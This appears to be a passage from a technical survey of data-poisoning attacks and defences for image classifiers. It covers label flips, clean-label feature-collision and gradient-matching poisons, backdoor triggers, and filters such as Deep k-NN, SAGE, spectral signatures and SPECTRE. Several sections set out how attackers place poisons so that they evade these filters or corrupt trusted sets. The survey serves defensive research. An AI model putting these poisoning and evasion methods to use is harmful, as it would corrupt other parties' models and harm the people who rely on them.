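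Dey and Islam also counted the images that an attacker could relabel without contradicting the labels of most of their neighbours. They found 265 dogs that could be relabelled as cats in this way, but no trucks that could be relabelled as deer. Two other pairs of classes had 72 and 82 such images, and about a quarter of the attack survived there as well. This fits the idea that flipped labels are more likely to survive where classes overlap, though the test included only one pair without overlap. Dey and Islam note that flips placed close together would protect one another, so an attacker could flip more labels than these counts suggest.

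The attacker was then allowed to choose label flips on dogs and cats that would score as normal. The class-mean check found only 1.4% of the flips designed to evade it, while the neighbour check found 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbour check was also harder to evade. With the same limit on how suspicious a flip could score, the attacker could place 579 flips against the class-mean check but only 5 against the neighbour check. Evading the checks also weakened the attacks, which succeeded less than about 30% of the time even when the defender deleted nothing. This attacker could choose which labels to flip but not what to change them to, so a stronger attacker might do better.

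Dey and Islam deleted suspect examples but never relabelled them. None of these studies shows how well majority-vote relabelling works against label flips designed to survive the vote.

### What happens around a memorised mistake

A linear classifier usually can't fit every wrong label, but a large neural network often can. The network may still do well on test data, because each wrong label affects the prediction only in a small region. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, showed how small this region can be. Suppose a model fits the corners of a triangle, or its equivalent in $d$ dimensions, and one corner has the wrong label. Copying the nearest corner's label gives the wrong answer in about $1/d$ of the interior, while interpolating between the corners does so in only $1/2^d$, which is about 0.1% in ten dimensions.

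Random test inputs will rarely land in such a region, but an attacker who can alter an input slightly may be able to push it into one. Belkin and colleagues suggested that this could explain why so many accurate networks are easy to fool. With enough data and some label noise everywhere, every input would have a misclassified point close by.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this into a theorem about how much data is enough. In its simplest form, suppose that $N$ separate balls of radius $\rho$ contain equal shares of the inputs, adding up to a fraction $c$ of them all. Each ball contains inputs from only one class. Random noise flips each training label with probability $\eta$. If the number of training samples is

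$$m\;\ge\;\frac{N}{\eta c}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every ball contains a mislabelled sample. Any two points in a ball are at most $2\rho$ apart. If a classifier fits all the training labels, an attacker who can move inputs by $2\rho$ can therefore make it misclassify at least a fraction $c$ of them.

For example, if 100 balls cover all the inputs and 1% of labels are wrong, about 76,000 samples are enough for a 95% chance that every input is vulnerable. Ordinary test error could still be zero, because the classifier could in principle be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

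Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea by adding random pixel noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1 to make 4,000 training images, then flipping some of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, the images were so alike that the network could not memorise the wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error (error on deliberately altered inputs) stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the network fitted every label. For some flip rates, its test error stayed close to zero while its adversarial error rose sharply. On the full MNIST dataset, wrong labels also raised adversarial error much faster than test error.

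In the simple task, most of the altered images that fooled the network ended up near mislabelled training images in its feature space. This supports the explanation more directly than the error rates do. The network fitted the correct labels first. Early in training it had a good boundary and few vulnerable inputs. It became more vulnerable as it fitted the wrong labels, so stopping training early may help.

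### Random mistakes and human mistakes

The theorem needs dense balls that each contain a single class, and real datasets may not have them. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed this requirement. Choose any bounded region $C$ that contains a share $\mu(C)$ of the inputs, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. If

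$$m\;\ge\;\frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least $\mu(C)/4$ for changes of size $\rho$.

The drawback of this generality is that $N$ can be enormous. For MNIST's 784 pixels and changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, Paleka and Sanyal estimated that the theorem could require $10^{784}$ training images, whereas experiments show the effect with about 50,000. A better proof cannot close this gap for all data and classifiers, because they also constructed a case in which a classifier remains robust even though the number of noisy samples it fits grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

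The way real networks draw their boundaries must therefore matter. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that a network bends its boundary more widely than it needs to, in directions where the real data do not vary. In their illustration, all the data lie on a horizontal line. The region the network misclassifies is very narrow on the line but widens just above it, like the top of a T. Many correctly classified points then lie directly below this region, and a small upward change pushes them into it.

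They also compared random flips with the most harmful flips an attacker could choose. Random flips guarantee at least half as much adversarial error as the attacker's flips if the changes to test inputs can be twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. Choosing the flips carefully may therefore matter less for adversarial error than it does for the test error of a linear classifier. But the result compares the minimum adversarial error that each kind of flip guarantees across all classifiers that fit the data, so it doesn't predict a particular network's error.

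Human labelling errors reduced robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on three versions of CIFAR-10: one with the original labels, one with labels decided by three annotators, who got about 9% wrong, and one with random errors at the same rate. The network trained on random errors was the easiest to fool, while the one trained on human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. Random errors also did more harm than human ones on CIFAR-100, where the annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong.

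This is probably because people mislabel unusual images. Those images have few others near them, so a wrong region around one affects few inputs. Random errors also occur in the middle of dense groups, where many inputs lie close to each mistake.

### Whether correcting labels restores adversarial robustness

There is little direct evidence on whether correcting wrong labels makes a network more robust. Paleka and Sanyal's comparison comes closest, because training on the original labels shows roughly what perfect relabelling would achieve. On CIFAR-10, perfect relabelling would have made the network trained on random label errors noticeably harder to fool, but would have hardly changed the one trained on human errors. They did not test an actual relabelling method, which would miss some errors and add others.

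Majority-vote relabelling might do better here than its overall accuracy suggests. It works best inside dense groups from a single class, where a wrong label also puts the most inputs at risk. It is least reliable for unusual images, where mistakes seem to do less harm. Relabelling the data and then measuring adversarial error could test this.

Even perfect labels would not make a network robust. Sanyal and colleagues constructed clean data that a straight line can separate perfectly, but every such line passes so close to some points that a small change moves them across it. A more winding boundary could separate the same data while staying farther from the points. More detailed labels can encourage networks to learn such a boundary. When they trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its outputs into broader groups, it was harder to fool than a network trained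 only on the broader groups.

Another option is to stop the network from fitting wrong labels. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, does this to some extent. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, about 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of them random, but it still fitted most of the random labels.

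Adversarial training also makes a network fail to learn some unusual images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on unaltered test images from 95% to 93% when the changes made to training images were small, and to 82% when they were larger. Sanyal and colleagues found test images that the network misclassified apparently because it had failed to learn similar training images.

### Shrinking a guaranteed distance without changing a label

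Correct labels don't rule out an attack on adversarial robustness. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, attacked a method that guarantees a minimum distance between an input and the decision boundary. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change to the input smaller than

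$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $r$ is the certified radius. With $\sigma=0.25$ and probabilities of 99% and 1%, the radius is 0.58. With 80% and 20%, the answer is the same but the radius is only 0.21.

The attacker makes tiny changes to training images from one class and leaves their labels correct. In the midpoint example, moving every negative training point 0.5 further from the boundary shifts the boundary by half that distance, from 0 to −0.25. A genuine negative input at −1.8 is still on the correct side, but its distance from the boundary falls from 1.8 to 1.55. Mehra and colleagues proved that the best attack on a one-dimensional classifier of this kind is to move all the points as far as possible in one direction.

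For neural networks, the attack searched for image changes that would reduce the average certified radius after training. The table shows results for the attacked class, the digit 8 in MNIST and ships in CIFAR-10. MACER trains models directly for a larger certified radius, and SmoothAdv uses adversarial training.

| Dataset and training method | $\sigma$ | Average certified radius, clean → poisoned | Certified accuracy, clean → poisoned |
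| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, random noise | 0.5 | 1.48 → 0.73 | 99% → 91% |
| MNIST, SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 1.41 → 1.04 | 99% → 94% |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.5 | 0.76 → 0.52 | 73% → 65% |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.06 | 86% → 27% |

In the first three rows, the radius fell by a quarter to a half, but accuracy fell by only 5 to 9 percentage points, so a defender who checked only accuracy might underestimate the damage. In the last row, accuracy collapsed too, and a routine test on ships would have revealed a problem.

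Attacks on the trained networks confirmed that the boundary had moved closer. Fooling the MNIST network trained with random noise at $\sigma=0.25$ took an average change of 3.27 before poisoning and 1.34 afterwards. The poison also worked when the defender used a training method the attacker had not expected. Since this is a clean-label attack, relabelling cannot undo it. A defender would have to detect the changes to the images, which Mehra and colleagues kept too small to see. Larger changes did more damage but were easier to notice.

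## Correctly labelled poison aimed at one test example

The simplest way to make a network misclassify one particular photograph is to add that photograph to the training set with the wrong label, but anyone who reviewed the labels could spot this. A clean-label attack can get the same result using only correctly labelled examples.

### A dog with the features of a fish

Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a certain photo of a fish, the target, as a dog. The attacker starts with an ordinary photo of a dog, the base image, and changes its pixels slightly until the network computes almost the same features for it as for the target. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found such a poison $p$ by solving

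$$p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, $t$ is the target and $b$ is the base image. The first term moves the poison towards the target in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and $\beta$ sets how close. A person would correctly label the result a dog, but in feature space it lies among the fish. This is called a feature collision.

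Now suppose the defender trains a linear classifier on these features, with a score $s(x)=w^\top\phi(x)+c$ that is positive for dogs. Training fits the poison's label, so $s(p)$ becomes positive. The target's score is

$$s(t)=s(p)-w^\top\bigl(\phi(p)-\phi(t)\bigr)$$

The two feature vectors are nearly identical, so the last term is small and the target's score is usually positive too. For example, if the poison scores 2, $w$ has length 0.5 and the two vectors are 3 units apart, the target scores at least 0.5. The boundary has shifted to put the poison on the positive side, and the target is now on that side too, although it was never in the training set.

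Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a pretrained image network, training only its last layer on 900 images each of dogs and fish. They ran the attack on 1,099 different targets, and a single poisoned image succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang, based on influence functions, had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

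Shafahi and colleagues also measured how far the boundary turned by comparing the weight vectors learned with and without the poison. The angle between them averaged 23 degrees, a large turn for one image in 1,801. Most of the turn happened during the first pass through the data. The classifier had more weights (2,048) than training images, so many different boundaries could fit every image, including the poison. The boundary probably turned mostly in directions where ordinary dogs and fish vary little, which would explain why accuracy hardly changed. Shafahi and colleagues did not expect one poison to succeed every time on tasks with more training data.

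### When the features move instead

The same attack failed on a small CIFAR-10 network when every layer was trained. The aim was to get an airplane classified as a frog by adding one poisoned frog image to the training data. Training on that image corrected the flaw in the earlier layers that had made its features resemble the airplane's. Its features moved back among those of the other frogs, and the airplane's features stayed where they were.

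The attack needed more poisons to work, so Shafahi and colleagues made 50, each from a different base image, and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. This made it hard for the network to learn features that separated the target from all 50 poisons, so when training moved the poisons' features towards the base class, the target's features moved with them. The last layer's boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree, but the target still ended up on the wrong side. A defender who compared only the last-layer boundaries of the clean and poisoned networks would therefore see almost no sign of the attack.

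With 50 poisons, about 60% of attempts to pass off a bird as a dog succeeded. Attempts to pass off an airplane as a frog succeeded 53% of the time for random targets and 70% of the time for the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence. The attack failed if all the poisons came from the same base image. Some of the blended frogs looked slightly wrong, which made them easier to notice than the single altered dog.

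Two later attacks are more reliable. Bullseye polytope (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) surrounds the target with several poisons whose average feature vector matches the target's, so the attack is more likely to work on a network that computes somewhat different features. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) uses gradient matching, which alters the poisons so that their combined gradient across all the network's layers points in the same direction as the gradient a mislabelled target would produce. This attack works even when the defender trains the network from scratch.

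### Comparing a label with its neighbours' labels

A poison that collides with a fish in feature space has mostly fish around it, but its label is "dog". *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this mismatch to filter the training data. For each training image, Deep k-NN finds the $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space and deletes the image if its label is not the most common one among them. Paudice and colleagues used a similar vote to correct flipped labels, but correcting the label would be a mistake here because the poison really is a picture of a dog.

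Peri and colleagues first tested the filter on 16 feature-collision attacks with 50 poisons each. The filter deleted 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and none of the attacks succeeded. A sphere filter caught 395 poisons and stopped half of the attacks.

The second test used convex polytope, a forerunner of bullseye polytope that surrounds the target with poisons but doesn't centre them on it. The defender adapted a ready-made network to a set of 500 images, five of them poisoned. Across 102 such attacks, Deep k-NN deleted all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. The sphere filter deleted almost as many poisons this time, 509, but also 9.1% of the clean images.

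The results depend on $k$. If $k$ is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons cannot form a majority in any neighbourhood. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, but can choose a large $k$. Peri and colleagues found that the convex polytope attack failed on every network they tried once $k$ was larger than the number of images per class. A very large $k$ deletes too much clean data. If $k$ is 200 and a class has 50 images, at most 50 of an image's neighbours can come from that class, and other classes may outvote it. Accuracy began to fall when $k$ was more than twice the class size and fell sharply beyond four times. They recommended a $k$ between one and two times the class size.

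Aghakhani and colleagues tested the filter against bullseye polytope, again with 50 images per class. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over eight networks.

| $k$ | Attack success with 5 poisons | Attack success with 10 poisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 49.3% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 26.5% |
| 16 | 0% | 8.0% |
| 22 | 0% | 0.3% |

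In both columns, the attack stops working when $k$ is about twice the number of poisons. At that value, the filter deletes about 26 images to catch five poisons, or 31 to catch ten.

Deep k-NN also needs enough images of the target's class. Peri and colleagues reduced the size of that class while keeping $k$ at 100, and the defence weakened once the class had less than 70% as many images as each of the other classes. It then had too few images to outvote the poisons and the other images that shared their label. Copying its images until all classes were the same size gave each image more votes and made the defence nearly perfect again.

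### Arrangements that survive the vote

An attacker can win the vote by adding more poisons than there are images in the target's class. When Aghakhani and colleagues tried this, most of the poisons went undetected and the attack still worked. The extra poisons only need to lie close to the others to supply votes, whether or not they affect the target directly. Tight groups of poisons similarly passed the k-NN outlier filter in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

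De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, tested the Deep k-NN filter against poison equal to 14% of a 500-image set. This is about 70 images, more than the 50 in the target's class. Among attacks that had worked without a defence, 66% of bullseye polytope attacks and 48% of gradient-matching attacks still succeeded after filtering, compared with 8% of feature-collision attacks.

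The target may also belong to none of the model's classes, as when an attacker wants to get an unfamiliar object past a classifier. Then no single class near the poisons can outvote them. Aghakhani and colleagues used photos of flowers as targets for a classifier of animals and vehicles. With $k=50$, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. The filter stopped it completely only when $k$ was above 150, and it then deleted more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

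Finally, poisons may not gather near the target, and Peri and colleagues acknowledged that their filter might work less well in that case. Gradient matching optimizes the poisons' effect on all of the network's parameters, so its objective doesn't require their last-layer features to resemble the target's.

De Gaspari and colleagues responded with a filter that uses more layers. It summarises an image by the mean and variance of its features at many depths of the network and compares this summary with the average for each class. It deletes the image if the closest class doesn't match the label. The filter cut the attack's success rate to about 4% for both bullseye polytope and gradient matching, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the poisons it missed wouldn't have changed the boundary anyway, so its recall understates how well it worked. The method needs a pretrained network that the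 attacker has not poisoned.

### Trusted sets that contain poison

Many other defences compare the training data with a trusted set, which is hard to build for clean-label attacks. For *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) hired 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poison from a different attack, and gave each set to three inspectors. The inspectors saw every image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

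The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisons when the attack had changed only the label, 11% when it had changed both the image and the label, and over 86% when it had changed only the image. Flagging 10% of the images at random would have missed 90%. They also flagged about 9% of the clean images. People might do better with images larger than CIFAR-10's tiny ones, but the study did not test this.

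If 1% of a dataset is this image-only poison and a defender picks 100 images at random to trust, the chance that at least one is poisoned is 63%. If inspectors with these error rates first remove every image they find suspicious, the chance falls only to about 61%.

Zeng and colleagues then put poisons into the trusted sets of five existing defences.

| Defence | Size of trusted set | Poisons in it | Result, clean trusted set → poisoned trusted set |
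| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency detector, which finds poisoned images | 100 | 1 | Poisons found: 99.95% → 3% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors from a trained network | 1,000 | 8 | Attack success: 13% → 82% |
| MNTD, which detects backdoored networks | 1,000 | 10 | Detection score: 99.9% → 63% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 1,000 | 30 | Attack success: 19% → 63% |
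| MW-Net, which down-weights wrong labels | 100 | 20 | Test accuracy: 91% → 82% |

Three of the five defences broke down when 1% or less of the trusted set was poisoned. MW-Net was much less sensitive. Even with 20% of its trusted set mislabelled, it did better than the 70% measured with no defence. I-BAU shows how a few poisons can do so much harm. It adds a trigger to some trusted images and retrains the network to ignore that trigger. If other images in the set already carry the attacker's trigger and label, the network learns from them the association that I-BAU is meant to erase.

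Automatic selection could replace the inspectors, but when Zeng and colleagues took the least suspicious images according to five outlier scores, the result often contained more poison than a random selection. Their own method, Meta-Sift, tries to split the data so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. If most of the data is clean, a model trained on the clean part should do badly on the poison. Meta-Sift gives each image a weight, adjusts the weights to increase this loss, and keeps the images with the highest weights.

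Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 without including a single poison, for each of the 12 attacks tested. Two adaptive attacks added noise to the poisons to make Meta-Sift rate them as clean. The poisons got higher weights, but none reached the top 1,000. Across the tests, Meta-Sift could reliably pick out only about 5% of a dataset as clean, which is enough for a trusted set but not for training a good model.

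### Learning from a few confirmed poisons

Someone who verifies that some images are clean may also confirm that others are poisoned. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of verified image. For CIFAR-10, its verified set had only 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

That is far too few to train a detector on. SAGE instead uses a network trained on a separate image collection, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. It compares every remaining training image $i$ with each verified image $j$ and computes a poison score:

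$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and $\tau$ sets how much extra weight the most similar images get. SAGE deletes the image if its score is at least 0.5. Since the verified set has ten clean images for every poison, an image is deleted only if it is clearly more similar to the poisons than to the clean images. With $\tau=13$, one of the values Han and colleagues report, its similarity to the poisons must be about 0.18 higher, assuming that it is equally similar to every member of each group.

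The tests of SAGE used CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images, and covered three attacks without triggers at three strengths. SAGE found an average of at least 480 poisons in every setting, and at most 5% of attacks succeeded. It discarded 1.5% to 2.0% of the data, and 35% to 51% of the discarded images were clean.

The table compares it with three other defences at the middle strength. EPIC deletes images with isolated gradients during training.

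| Defence | Bullseye polytope: attack success | Poisons found / images deleted | Gradient matching: attack success | Poisons found / images deleted | Test accuracy under gradient matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | – | 95% | – | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 0% | 496 / 832 | 5% | 480 / 897 | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 0% | 176 / 363 | 10% | 39 / 225 | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 35% | 84 / 1,000 | 40% | 51 / 1,000 | 89.5% |
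| EPIC | 15% | 481 / 9,237 | 5% | 60 / 20,174 | 87.9% |

SAGE was the only defence that found nearly all the poison without deleting a large part of the dataset. EPIC matched SAGE's success rate against gradient matching but deleted 40% of the images. EPIC can reduce accuracy more on small datasets. In De Gaspari and colleagues' tests with 500 images, it blocked every attack but reduced accuracy from 89% to at most 74%. Both defences cut the success rate of feature collision to zero in every setting, but that attack succeeded only 15% to 35% of the time without a defence.

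The comparison is unfair to Meta-Sift, which is designed to pick out a small clean set. Han and colleagues instead used it to delete the 1,000 images it ranked lowest.

The gradient-matching results are also hard to interpret. Deep k-NN deleted only 39 of 500 poisons, yet attack success fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell by almost 5 points, which is more than deleting less than 0.5% of the training images should cause. The networks with and without a defence may therefore have differed in some other way, such as their training settings, and this could also explain part of the fall in attack success. Retraining after deleting 225 random images would have been a useful check. SAGE's detection counts don't have this problem, because they don't depend on how the final network was trained.

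SAGE was less thorough on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It found 126 of 250 poisons and deleted 61 clean images. Attack success still fell from 30% to 10%, but with 20 trials that is a change from six successes to two.

Han and colleagues also tried four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker adds a trigger only to images that belong to the attacker's target class. Narcissus optimises the trigger. The three Wicked attacks use simpler triggers and choose the most effective images to put them on. Poison made up 1% of the training set.

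| Backdoor | Attack success, no defence → SAGE | Test accuracy, no defence → SAGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narcissus | 91% → 13% | 95.2% → 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% → 27% | 94.7% → 94.9% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% → 34% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% → 46% | 94.7% → 94.7% |

The attacks became weaker but still worked often enough to be dangerous. Only one defence did better against all four attacks, and it reduced accuracy to between 46% and 55%. These tests did not include Deep k-NN, Meta-Sift or EPIC.

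Han and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. They argue that an attacker would not know which images the defender will verify and might not have access to the network that SAGE uses to compare them. But SAGE also relies on the verified poisons resembling the others. Even without that knowledge or access, an attacker could make the poisons more varied, which would leave some of them unlike any verified example, though each might then affect the target less.

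They also did not test what happens when a poison is wrongly verified as clean. Suppose an image is equally similar to all the poisons in the verified set. If one of those poisons is marked clean and two are marked as poison, the image's score is at most two thirds. With two marked clean, the score drops below one half and SAGE keeps the image.

Finding the first two poisons may take the most effort. At a poison fraction of 1%, a perfect inspector choosing images at random would have to examine about 200 to find two. Inspectors with the error rates from Zeng and colleagues' study would have to examine about 1,400, and would wrongly flag around 130 clean images. Han and colleagues have in mind slower, more careful work, such as a forensic investigation after an attack. The defender may then already know which image was the target and can start by examining the training images closest to it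 in feature space.

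## Backdoors: removing samples that share a hidden trigger

Unlike a targeted attack, which aims at one input, a backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger. Its poisons therefore have something in common that a filter can look for. SAGE does this by comparing training images with confirmed poisons. Several other filters need no confirmed poisons, because a network that has learned a backdoor often already separates the poisons from the clean samples.

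### A boundary that moves only where clean data never lie

The one-dimensional data from earlier has honest negatives at −1.8 and −5.8 and honest positives at +2. We add a second feature $x_2$ that is zero in every honest sample. The attacker copies some of the negatives, sets $x_2$ to 1 as the trigger, and labels the copies positive. Suppose training then produces the score $x_1+8x_2$. The boundary on $x_1$ is still at 0 when $x_2=0$, so every honest input gets the same label as before, but it moves to −8 when $x_2=1$. A negative at −5.8 with the trigger therefore scores +2.2, and the model classifies it as positive.

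As with the one-poison backdoor, deleting the poisons returns the second weight to zero and doesn't move the boundary at $x_2=0$. A defender who tests only on clean data therefore measures the same accuracy before the attack, after it and after a successful repair.

Manoj and Blum (2021) proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that linear classifiers are vulnerable to this attack whenever the clean data leave some directions unused. If enough directions are unused, a random one will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the clean data lie. The number of poisoned samples required depends on the classifier's complexity and the success rate the attacker wants. It doesn't grow with the number of clean samples, so the poisoned samples can be a tiny fraction of a large dataset.

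### Spectral signatures

For a neural network, the trigger is a very useful clue during training, because it is enough to predict the label of every poison. The network tends to give it a large effect on the features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find the poisons. Their filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on the uncleaned data.
2. For each class, compute the feature vector $\phi(x_i)$ of every sample with that label, and subtract the class mean $\bar\phi$.
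3. Find the top singular vector $v$, which is the direction in which the centred vectors vary most.
4. Give each sample the score $\tau_i=\bigl((\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi)^\top v\bigr)^2$, its squared distance from the mean in that direction.
5. Delete the samples with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and the filter deletes 1.5 times that many from every class. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, that is 375 images from each of the ten classes, or about 7.5% of the dataset.

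The spectral signatures method looks for poison along the main direction of the data, whereas the SVD filter for linear classifiers deleted samples that lay outside the main directions.

The method needs features from the poisoned network. When Tran and colleagues applied it to the raw pixels, natural differences between the images hid the trigger. Dey and Islam's neighbour check, by contrast, did badly when it used the poisoned network's features on dog and cat images with flipped labels.

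### How far apart the poisons must be

Suppose a share $q$ of the samples in a class are poisons. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the mean feature vectors of the poisons and the clean samples, and suppose that neither group has a standard deviation above $\sigma$ in any direction. The covariance matrix of the whole class, which describes its spread in every direction, is

$$\Sigma=(1-q)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+q\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}}+q(1-q)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

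The last term adds a variance of $q(1-q)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ only along the line between the two means. Once this exceeds $\sigma^2$, the direction of greatest variance must lean towards $\Delta$. To reach that threshold, the means have to be about $4.6\sigma$ apart if 5% of the class is poison, and about $10\sigma$ apart if 1% is.

The scores of the two groups must also differ enough for a threshold to separate them. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share $q$ of any group lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt q$ from its mean in a given direction. The two means should therefore be about $2\sigma/\sqrt q$ apart along $v$, which is $4\sigma^2/q$ when squared. Since $v$ may not point exactly along $\Delta$, it may capture only two thirds of the squared gap. Dividing by two thirds gives the condition that Tran and colleagues state:

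$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{q}$$

Some threshold then keeps less than a fraction $q$ of the poisons and removes less than a fraction $q$ of the clean samples. For a class with 5% poison, the gap has to be about $11\sigma$. Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, so real features may need a much smaller gap. Still, the condition shows that poison could escape by being rarer or by having features closer to those of the clean samples.

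In the experiments, adding car images with a trigger to the cat class raised the largest singular value of that class's covariance matrix from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, using small coloured marks as triggers and adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The table shows four of the sixteen results.

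| Poisons' label | Poisons added | Attack success before | Poisons left | Attack success after | Same error in a network trained on clean data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Clean accuracy was 92.2–92.9% before cleaning and 92.2–93.0% afterwards, so it revealed neither the backdoor nor its removal. The filter found fewer poisons when the attack was weaker, which makes sense if a network that relies less on the trigger also separates the poisons less clearly. The filter still worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one pet class, which made the clean samples more varied.

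### Activation clustering

The spectral signatures method requires a guess at the number of poisoned samples and deletes images from every class, poisoned or not. Activation clustering avoids both problems by looking for two separate groups within each class. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) took the outputs of a network's last hidden layer for each class, compressed them to ten numbers per sample and split them into two clusters with k-means.

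K-means always produces two clusters, even in a class without poison, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is suspicious. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the cluster and use it to classify the excluded samples. If the cluster is clean, the network's predictions mostly match the labels. If it consists of mislabelled poison, the network mostly assigns the samples to their original class. A faster test compares the sizes of the clusters, since a clean class tends to split more evenly than one with a small amount of poison.

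When poisoned images made up 10% of each class of handwritten digits, the clusters separated them from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also found every poisoned sample in a set of film reviews and in a set of traffic signs, where the attacker had labelled stop signs that had a sticker on them as speed limit signs.

The second network's predictions also give the defender a likely correct label for each poisoned sample. Chen and colleagues relabelled these samples and continued training the original network on them. On a digit dataset in which 33% of samples were poisoned, the error rate on a mixture of clean and poisoned test images fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6% for every digit. This took 14 passes over the relabelled samples, compared with 80 passes over the full dataset to train a new network.

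### SPECTRE

SPECTRE, a 2021 filter, builds on spectral signatures but first corrects for the natural spread of the clean data. Suppose the clean features have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 1% of the class is poison shifted by 10 units in the second direction. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to about 2. Spectral signatures would still use the first direction, which has the larger variance, and miss the poison. If the defender rescales the features so that the clean variance is 1 in every direction, the poison's direction has the largest variance.

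But the defender doesn't know which samples are clean, and rescaling by the variance of the whole class would erase the signature by making the variance 1 in every direction. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, which a small group of outliers cannot change much. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes this as amplifying the spectral signature of the poisons.

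*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, along with SCAn, a statistical test for whether a class contains two groups. Most attacks used 150 poisoned samples. The table shows attack success rates after cleaning and retraining, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
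| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet (small patch) | 99.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Blend (faint image over the whole picture) | 89.0% | 58.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 5.7% |
| ISSBA (trigger varies with the image) | 95.3% | 1.1% | 95.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies with the image) | 97.5% | 72.4% | 69.7% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 40.8% | 62.2% | 32.9% | 1.6% |
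| TaCT (works on one source class) | 96.5% | 96.4% | 65.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

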